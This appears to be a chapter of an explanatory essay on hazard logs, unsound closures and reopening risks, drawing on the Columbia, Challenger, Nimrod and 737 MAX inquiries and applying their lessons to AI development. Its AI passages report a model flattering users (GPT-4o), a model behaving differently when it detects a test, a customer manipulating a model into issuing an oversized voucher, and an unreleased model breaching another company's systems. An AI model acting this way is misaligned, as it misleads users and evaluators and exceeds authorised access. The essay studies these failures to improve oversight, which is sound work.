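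Most AI devices reach the American market by another route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lin and colleagues' 2025 review in *JAMA Health Forum* examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Nearly half did not report the study's design, and fewer than 1% reported outcomes for patients. About 95% gave no demographic information, so an outsider reading them could not have noticed a problem like the one with the younger women. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but hospitals choosing a device usually can't see it.

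Manufacturers have had international guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning only since June 2026. NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, praises the guidance's list of hazards in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), but finds little on how to measure them, such as how many patients a study needs. The guidance also excludes large language models and other generative AI. NSF considers that boundary hard to draw because a device can use a language model merely to sort cases into categories.

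### People who get none of the benefit

Weighing benefit against risk works fairly well for medical devices because the patient who might be harmed is usually the one who might be helped. Patients can also usually refuse, and they have a doctor to advise them. Staff exposed to radiation from a scanner are one exception, and ISO covers risks to people other than the patient. It also recognises that people view a risk differently if exposure seems involuntary.

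Many AI systems lack these features. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications saves time, but applicants the AI wrongly rejects lose a chance at a job. Someone killed in an attack planned with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot.

Suppose an AI system for designing chemicals saves 1,000 lives a year, spread evenly over a population of 100 million. It also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills all 100,000 people in one town. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, a tenth of the number of lives saved. But each person in the town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the system each year, which is ten times HSE's guideline limit for the public, and only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved by it. The people in the town would be right to refuse the system, even though its total expected benefit outweighs its expected harm.

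One reply is that everyone gains from technical progress in the long run, so the townspeople should count the benefits of other inventions too. This argument is more convincing when risks are small and fall on different people each time, but it doesn't help a town that carries a large risk every year.

The EU regulation exempts certain products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses worn only for appearance, from this weighing. They have no health benefit to set against the risk, so they must present either no risk or no more than a "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. An AI developer could set a similar limit on the risk its system poses to people who don't use it, and refuse to exceed that limit however much users would benefit. The developer would gain from a loose limit, so those people or their representatives would need a say in setting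 it.

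## How are hazards closed too early or only on paper?

Committees weighing a device's risk against its benefit and regulators reading a safety case both work mostly from the hazard log, so an error in the log can lead even careful reviewers to a bad decision. People sometimes close an entry before they have the evidence to justify it. The result may be a paper closure, in which a hazard is recorded as controlled while the machine is still unsafe. Inquiries into three accidents show how this happens.

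### Foam on the space shuttle

The space shuttle launched attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. In January 2003, a piece of this foam broke off and hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia. Columbia broke up on its return just over two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts.

The foam came from the bipod ramp, near a point where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the left ramp on at least six earlier flights, although NASA's original requirements ruled out debris that could endanger the crew. The first known loss was on mission STS-7 in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away. NASA recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the shuttle's damaged heat-protection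 tiles. The readiness papers for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause.

The repair was real and necessary, but it could not make foam stick to the next tank. Each flight used a new one.

After a second known foam loss in 1990, engineers did look for a cause. They suspected that trapped gas was popping the foam off, so they made small vent holes to release the gas and closed the anomaly. In 2003 NASA was still studying whether this explanation was right, and the Board's experiments suggested that other causes might be involved.

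STS-50 lost an even larger piece of foam in June 1992 and returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices each opened an anomaly. The Integration Office, which dealt with how the shuttle's parts affected each other, closed its anomaly two days before the next launch by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The tank office closed its own on the grounds that foam loss was not a safety issue.

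These labels contradicted each other under NASA's definitions. An accepted risk was a real threat that NASA could not completely eliminate, but the circumstances that produced it were unlikely to recur. The other label meant there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. Neither fitted well, since foam had now come off the same ramp at least three times and had just gouged a tile.

In October 2002, foam from the ramp hit a booster rocket on STS-112. The specialists who reviewed the launch photographs recommended recording another anomaly. The shuttle programme instead gave the tank office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA planned to fly twice before it had an answer. The Board thought pressure to deliver a space station module on time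 influenced the decision to keep flying.

Programme rules required readiness reviews to discuss unresolved anomalies but not unresolved actions. The STS-112 foam loss had been relabelled as an action, and the review papers for Columbia's last flight do not discuss it.

### Challenger's O-rings

Seventeen years earlier, the shuttle Challenger had broken up shortly after launch, also killing seven people. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one as a backup. NASA managers told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) how they had tracked the problem, which the Commission traced back to a 1977 test. In that test, pressure made the joint open slightly, whereas the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters,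 called for a redesign.

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981. Marshall gave tracking numbers to other flight anomalies but not to this one, so there was no entry to keep open.

In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA waived that requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. One manager involved told the Commission he had still expected the backup to work most of the time. Some tracking documents kept the old classification long afterwards.

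After O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters eroded again in February 1984, staff recorded why they considered it safe to keep flying. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a laboratory test. The margin was only about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the first ring in a joint would seal. In April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches. The second ring eroded too, but it held.

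Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's 1980 guidelines, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a looser test, which required only that the latest damage be within previous experience and that the earlier analysis still hold. He waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's.

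The constraint covered the nozzle joints but not the "field joints" between the booster's segments, one of which failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. He replied that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that the leak check had used too little pressure to reveal the fault. Later nozzles got a higher-pressure check, which the field joints already had.

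But the stronger check could also blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Field joints had one problem in the first nine flights, but after Marshall raised the test pressure for all field joints, more than half of flights had a field joint problem. NASA and Thiokol both knew that the check could contribute to erosion, and they kept it to make sure the rings sealed.

On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem closed for both kinds of joint. Thiokol had proposed this in December, and one of its engineers said Marshall had asked it to. Mulloy told the Commission that he had rejected the proposal because the problem wasn't resolved, and that staff had entered the closure by mistake while the proposal was still under review. The entry cited a report on improvements to the seals, so a reader could easily have taken plans for a better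 joint as evidence about the joints on the launch pad.

Because the problem was now marked closed, nobody flagged it as an open constraint at Challenger's readiness review. This may have made little difference, since Mulloy had waived the constraint each time it came up.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had collected in a bay beside an exposed hot-air pipe, probably after overflowing during in-flight refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

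Three organisations worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed it off without reading them at all.

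The entries were correctly marked as open, so anyone who looked at H73 could have seen that the work was unfinished. The false closure happened when people treated the whole safety case as complete.

The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, a trade publication, the team's former leader said the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable". He accepted that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

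The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the mistakes behind such ratings. The safety case credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system that it did not have. It described the pipe as in use only when the engines started, but crews used it throughout flight. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, yet by 2006 the fleet had a leak every fortnight. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, that many leaks would have required about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

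People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected much of this, but they were not involved enough. Operators at the Nimrod's base in Scotland did not know the safety case existed.

### Treating survival as proof

Each of these hazards had existed for a long time without killing anyone. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As damage to Challenger's O-rings grew worse, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. At the readiness review after STS-112, the tank project manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which foam was known to have come off the bipod ramp.

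The 3/*n* rule shows how little this proves. Even if all 112 flights were comparable, they would support only an upper bound of about 1 in 37 on the chance that foam destroys a shuttle on any one flight. The three known losses from the ramp are weaker evidence still. Let *p* be the chance that such a loss is fatal:

(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.63

Three lucky escapes are therefore compatible with a 63% chance that the next loss would destroy the shuttle. The same presentation also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed.

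NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate of a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The calculation left out the three earliest known losses, included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen a loss, and made no allowance for flights without usable pictures. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%.

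The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings or large pieces of foam to hit the tiles. Each time either happened without causing an accident, it was good news that the last line of defence had held, but NASA also learned that an earlier one had failed.

### Reasons to close and reviewers who agree

NASA's rule that an anomaly needed an answer before the next launch was meant to force repairs, but it also gave everyone with a launch date to meet a reason to accept a weak answer. After STS-87, a 1997 flight with heavy tile damage, NASA used nine flights to test a fix for foam loss from another part of the tank. The fix didn't work, and NASA eventually closed the anomaly as an "accepted risk".

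Measuring progress by the number of closed entries creates a similar incentive. On that measure, the Nimrod log would have looked 60% complete while H73 was still open. A manager who wants to improve the figure quickly will start with the easy hazards and leave the hardest until the deadline, when there is least time to examine them. Reporting the catastrophic hazards separately would at least make the delay visible.

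Two of these programmes had independent reviewers, who should resist such pressure, but the reviewers did not stop the errors. QinetiQ was working for the project team whose safety case it was supposed to question, and Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". At NASA, the head of safety questioned the reasoning on foam. Those at the meeting then agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more accurate, but the shuttle flew with the same foam, and nobody updated the hazard report that the acceptance relied on.

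### Do safety cases invite confirmation?

Some critics think that asking for a safety case makes these errors more likely, because someone whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave said safety cases tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to turn attention to what could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has similarly argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

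Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, describes how a neat argument can discourage further questions. A diagram might present the hazard log as evidence for the claim that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated. This looks complete, but the reader has to open the log to find out whether it supports the claim, and the Nimrod's log would not have supported it.

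The dispute has carried over to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses two criticisms of safety cases. Greenblatt argues that they make developers reason worse, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to badly done safety cases. In established industries, engineers are supposed to start a safety case early enough to change the design, gather evidence about risks throughout development, and keep reviewing it until the system is retired. They also point out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

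This is a fair account of the method, but it only partly answers the criticism. British military rules already required a safety case for the Nimrod, and the people who produced it still assumed the aircraft was safe. Renaming it a "risk case" would probably not have helped if the same people had written it for the same customer. Kelly's own remedy is more practical, which is to have people skilled at challenging safety cases as well as people skilled at writing them.

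### How common are bad closures?

Accident inquiries can't show how often closures are unsound because, as with the Osprey, they cover only the failures. Suppose that 1% of closures are unsound and that only unsound closures lead to accidents. Inquiries would then find an unsound closure behind every accident, even though 99% of closures were sound. Investigators also know which entry mattered, while the people who closed it saw it as one problem among many.

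NASA could also close a problem by dealing with its cause. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and damaged the structure underneath. Investigators traced the debris to a coating on the nose of a booster, and NASA closed the problem because later boosters would have an improved coating.

An organisation can estimate its own rate of unsound closures by auditing a random sample of closed entries. If 30 of 300 closures are unsound, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one is unsound, the same sample has a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore reveal that a log is generally unreliable, but it is likely to miss a single lethal mistake. It makes sense to check every closed entry that involves a catastrophic hazard and sample the rest.

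Auditors have to look at the machine as well as the paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority repeats a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was actually happening. An auditor who visited the Nimrod's bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression system.

Searching for counter-evidence can also turn up problems that nobody logged. When the Columbia Board made NASA recheck its pictures, NASA found two losses of ramp foam, from 1992 and 1994, that it had missed at the time. NASA could have done this search before the accident.

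Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from accidents, not trials. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is the closest to a proper test, but we can't judge from it how well the same changes would work for safety arguments, which often have no simple measurement to recheck.

### The same errors in AI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively and tend to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that its tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this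 the wrong decision.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so the good scores were evidence about other hazards. The testers' unease was the only direct evidence about flattery. NASA had made a similar choice when it preferred a reassuring calculation to its photograph specialists' recommendation.

A relevant test can still miss a hazard. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, and its test would detect that ability half the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to:

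(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

The result is useful, but it does not justify writing "no cyberattack risk" in the log. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of an AI safety case for offering evidence for a claim of this kind without an argument connecting the two. More generally, they object that developers treat a model as safe because they couldn't find a problem just before release. Aircraft makers rely on design decisions that make a crash unlikely, as well as on tests.

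Tests may also be unrepresentative because a model can detect them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about 13% of automated test conversations included a comment from the model that it might be in a test. Anthropic then repeated some of the tests while suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Bad behaviour became more common in some cases, but Anthropic judged that the model still compared well with earlier ones and released it. That decision is open to dispute, but Anthropic had looked for a reason its own evidence might be misleading, which the Nimrod team failed to do.

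Developers also revise their safety commitments as their models become more capable. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

That argument may be right, but it is about competitors and does not make the model any less dangerous. A developer that continues for this reason is accepting a higher risk and should record that in its log. If it instead moved the threshold and marked the hazard closed, a later reader could not tell that the risk had stayed the same.

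## When must a closed hazard be reopened?

Even a sound closure can become invalid, because it applies to one version of a system, used in a certain way, and rests on what people knew when they signed it. If any of these changes, the hazard must be reopened, which means someone checks whether the closure still holds. The check may lead to new mitigations, or an engineer may close the hazard again the same day.

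Military rules list most of the events that should prompt a check on a closed hazard. According to AcqNotes, American programmes must watch for changes in a system's interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, and for new data on accidents and the system's condition. In British military aviation, the Ministry of Defence expects duty holders to revisit their safety arguments periodically, and whenever something suggests a change in the assumptions or analysis. Here are the main triggers, applied to the invented infusion pump.

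| Trigger | Rule behind it | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Design or software change | Later changes must not invalidate an earlier acceptance (UK Ministry of Defence) | An update alters how the pump reads its table of dose limits |
| New use or users | Programmes track changes in users and missions (AcqNotes) | Hospitals start lending the pump to patients at home |
| Incident or near miss | Teams use accident and near-miss records to keep risk assessments valid (UK Ministry of Defence) | A nurse spots a tenfold rate just before starting the pump |
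| New evidence on probability | Someone must formally accept a risk again if it is higher than people thought (AcqNotes) | A survey finds one slip in 20,000 infusions, not one in 100,000 |
| Failed assumption | Duty holders revisit the argument (Ministry of Defence) | Nurses use basic mode three times as often as expected |
| New duty holder | The newcomer reviews every existing risk to life (Ministry of Defence) | Joan Pike retires |

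The last trigger is useful even though Pike's departure doesn't change the pump. Her successor will have to answer for the risk, and someone who didn't make the original argument is more likely to notice a weak point in it.

### Assumptions that someone can check

These triggers are of little use if nobody recorded what the closure relied on. The earlier estimate of four tenfold overdoses a year assumed 10 million infusions a year, one slip per 100,000 infusions, and 4% of infusions in basic mode. If hospitals adopt a new drug that the library doesn't list, and basic mode's share rises to 12%, twelve overdoses a year would reach patients. A review of design changes would miss this increase because the pump hasn't changed.

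The entry could instead state the 4%, set 6% as the limit for reopening the hazard, and name the person who counts basic-mode infusions each month. That person would notice the rise within weeks. If an assumption has no limit, as in "basic mode is rare", nobody can prove that it has failed.

When the company makes a change itself, change control, the process for approving alterations to a system, should identify the affected entries. The UK Ministry of Defence wants this process to show how each change affects hazards, and the American standard suggests including risk staff in it. Each entry needs a list of the parts, software versions, settings and shared safeguards it depends on. An engineer who wants to replace an alarm can then search the log and find the 100 entries that rely on it. The search will miss any dependency that nobody recorded, so someone who knows the system well still has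 to ask what else the change might affect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions the new engines tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

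At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, about a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees.

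Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how demanding the requirements were for the design, procedures and training, and it depended heavily on how pilots would respond. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, need no exceptional skill or strength, immediately adjust the tail to relieve the force on their controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised.

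Boeing expected pilots to react within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in November 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never shared it with the FAA.

Accounts of what Boeing reassessed after the 2016 change don't quite match. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments on the updated software. Both could be true if Boeing repeated the simulator check but not the fuller analysis.

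The simulator tests that the NTSB examined were too easy because Boeing moved the tail directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that a real sensor failure would also cause.

News of the change also failed to reach the people reviewing the hazard. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not submit its revised hazard assessment to the FAA, The Columbian reported. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know this when he recommended leaving its approval to Boeing. Indonesia's accident report found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified, according to Anchorage Daily News (2019).

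Boeing replies that it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The House committee also found that an FAA review that was never finalised had identified gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules. If that review was right, a manufacturer could quadruple the power of a flight-control function and comply with the rules without the regulator's safety engineers reopening the case.

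On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA began a detailed review of MCAS more than two months later. The FAA had estimated that the MAX might crash 15 more times without a fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

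On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The NTSB reports that the crew discussed the switches that cut power to the tail's motor, and apparently used them. By then MCAS had left the aircraft badly out of balance, and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

After the first crash, the FAA had to decide whether the old assessment still held and whether people should keep flying in the meantime. Reopening a hazard entry settles only the first question. An estimate of 15 more crashes makes the decision to let flights continue hard to defend, even without hindsight.

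### Which changes reopen the case?

The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them, according to the inspector general's final report, quoted in The Columbian. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) recommended updating the FAA's rule on changed products and still lists that recommendation as open.

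European railway law has a more explicit test. If a change affects safety, the railway judges its significance on six criteria:

- how bad a failure could be
- how new the change is to the industry or the company
- how complex it is
- whether staff can monitor its effects
- whether they can undo it
- what it adds up to when combined with recent changes that each seemed insignificant

Only a significant change needs the independent review, but the railway must document its reasons for calling a change insignificant. Such reasons would have been hard to give for MCAS, a system that could cause a crash and that Boeing had never before put on a commercial aircraft.

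The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also uses a flowchart and examples to specify when a change still needs a new submission.

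Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its eye-scanning software every month, provided that each version finds at least 87% of diseased eyes in a fresh set of images. The company has a clear limit, and the FDA doesn't have to review 12 submissions a year. The limit has to be fixed, because if each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, 12 updates could lower the figure from 87% to 75% without breaking the rule.

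The EU AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to be assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system is legally new, and a customer who makes such a change becomes its provider. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

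In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) applies this definition to a tool that ranks job applicants. Using the tool to pick existing staff for promotion, and adding analysis of video recordings, would probably be a substantial modification. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist is a less clear case, though it can change the risk without any new code. Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. The more changes a provider foresees there, the fewer will count as substantial, so assessors should be wary of a plan that lists little more than "improvements to accuracy".

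A change can also pass the test and still cause trouble in another system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from one company to score patients' risk before surgery. Software from a second company uses the score to decide how closely to watch each patient afterwards. The first company recalibrates its scores, as its approved plan allows, and they become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second company tested its alarms on the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well even though they haven't changed.

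### Models that change every few weeks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 brought back sycophancy, a hazard that the previous version had largely kept under control. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These updates often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The withdrawn update added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

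Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A hazard log entry for flattery that named this signal as the mitigation could have caught the problem, because any change to the rewards, however harmless it looked, would have reopened the entry.

OpenAI had reason to keep such an entry, because its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for model behaviour has a section against flattery. OpenAI has since concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

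The company could at least undo the change. It finished the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people.

### New risks from the same model

Late on that Sunday, before restoring the old version, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This removed much of the problem without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Changes outside the weights can also create hazards. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself.

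A new tool can create a way around a mitigation that still works as designed. In the earlier refund example, separate software blocks any refund above $50. Suppose the company later lets the model also issue store vouchers. A customer could then get around the limit by talking the model into issuing a $500 voucher, even though neither the limit nor the model has changed.

Letting a model work for longer without supervision raises the risk too. If it makes a harmful mistake on one step in 1,000, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

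10 steps: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

500 steps: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Someone who accepted the risk for ten-step tasks has not accepted it for 500-step tasks.

Better prompting is harder to track because the developer may have no part in it. Closing a hazard because a model can't do something dangerous assumes that the testers got the best performance out of it. If a user publishes a better way to prompt the model, that assumption may suddenly fail. Someone at the developer has to watch for such discoveries, since change control won't detect them.

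Schnurr suggests that EU guidance on substantial modification should cover new tools, revised prompts and changes to filters or human oversight, as well as changes to the model. A developer could use the same list for its own change control. The legal test fits general-purpose systems poorly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with.

### Between reopening everything and reopening nothing

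Suppose a developer has 300 closed entries and needs two hours to review each. Reviewing all of them at every monthly update would take 7,200 hours a year, the work of about four people. Weekly updates would require about 17 people. A large AI company could afford that, but people who reread the same 300 entries every week would soon stop reading them carefully. The review would also delay updates that fix a hazard.

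Unsound closures build up slowly if closed hazards are never reopened. If each update had a 1 in 200 chance of undermining any given closure, about 18 of the 300 closures would be unsound after 12 updates. Every signature in the log would also be for a version that nobody runs any more.

One compromise is to reopen only the entries that a change could affect. This works well for changes to tools, filters and prompts, whose connections engineers can mostly trace, but much less well for retraining, because new weights can alter any of the model's behaviour.

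After retraining a model, a developer could run an automatic test for every entry and reopen those whose results have changed. But if each of the 300 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer will reopen about 15 entries by mistake after every update. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real changes.

Acceptance of a risk can also expire. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The second condition is useful because it can apply to a model whose weights haven't changed. Like the last of the railway criteria, it catches small changes that add up.

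Some entries can stay closed through most updates. The entry for tenfold doses relies on hard limits in separate software, so retraining the model is no reason to reopen it. A change to the limits or a new way round them would be.

There is little evidence on which of these methods works best. With GPT-4o, monitoring after release found within two days what earlier tests had missed. This one case favours close monitoring and quick rollback for hazards that are easy to see and do limited harm at first. The same approach would be a poor way to find out that an update helps people make biological weapons, because rolling back the update can't retract information that someone has already obtained. Programmes should reopen entries for such hazards before each release that could affect them, even if this delays the release.

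## Who accepts the risks of frontier AI models now?

No outside body has to approve a frontier AI model before a company releases it in the United States or the EU. The company's executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the table below, the Anthropic column follows the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and the OpenAI column follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

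| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Internal specialists, who write a Risk Report every three to six months and a system card for each new model | Staff, who write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards |
| Advises | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that assesses the residual risk |
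| Decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The CEO, or someone the CEO appoints |
| Can overrule | Not specified, though some decisions need the board's approval | The board |
| What the board sees | The decision, the Risk Report and employees' comments on it, after approval | A board committee oversees major releases and can ask for reports |
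| Not specified | What happens if the two signatories disagree | Which documents the committee gets without asking |

Google DeepMind and Meta have been less specific about who accepts the risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an "appropriate" governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council, to find the safety case adequate before a general release. Meta's framework, published the same month, let a "leadership team" approve a model, ask for more tests or require more mitigations. Both procedures may have changed since.

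The American military sends larger risks to more senior officials, whereas Anthropic escalates a decision based on the argument for it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. If the case depends on the model's benefits, the CEO and the officer can approve an equally large risk alone. A very large risk seems worth a board's approval whatever the argument, though it makes sense to single out the argument about competitors, since any company in a race can use it.

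Anthropic's board may also see the full assessment late, because a Risk Report covers models already in public use and can come months after their release. Anthropic does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and it briefs the trust regularly.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of the thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model can do. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and Critical requires stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

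The main argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test for a capability before anyone gets hurt, without guessing how many criminals will try to use the model. A threshold also gives engineers a target date for building safeguards, because they can see a capability approaching. OpenAI had announced some weeks earlier that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it was already strengthening its monitoring and security in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

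The argument for risk thresholds is that two models with the same capability can be very different in how dangerous they are. Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model to build a weapon, safeguards stop 95% of them, and the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point for each group that gets through. The added risk is:

20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year

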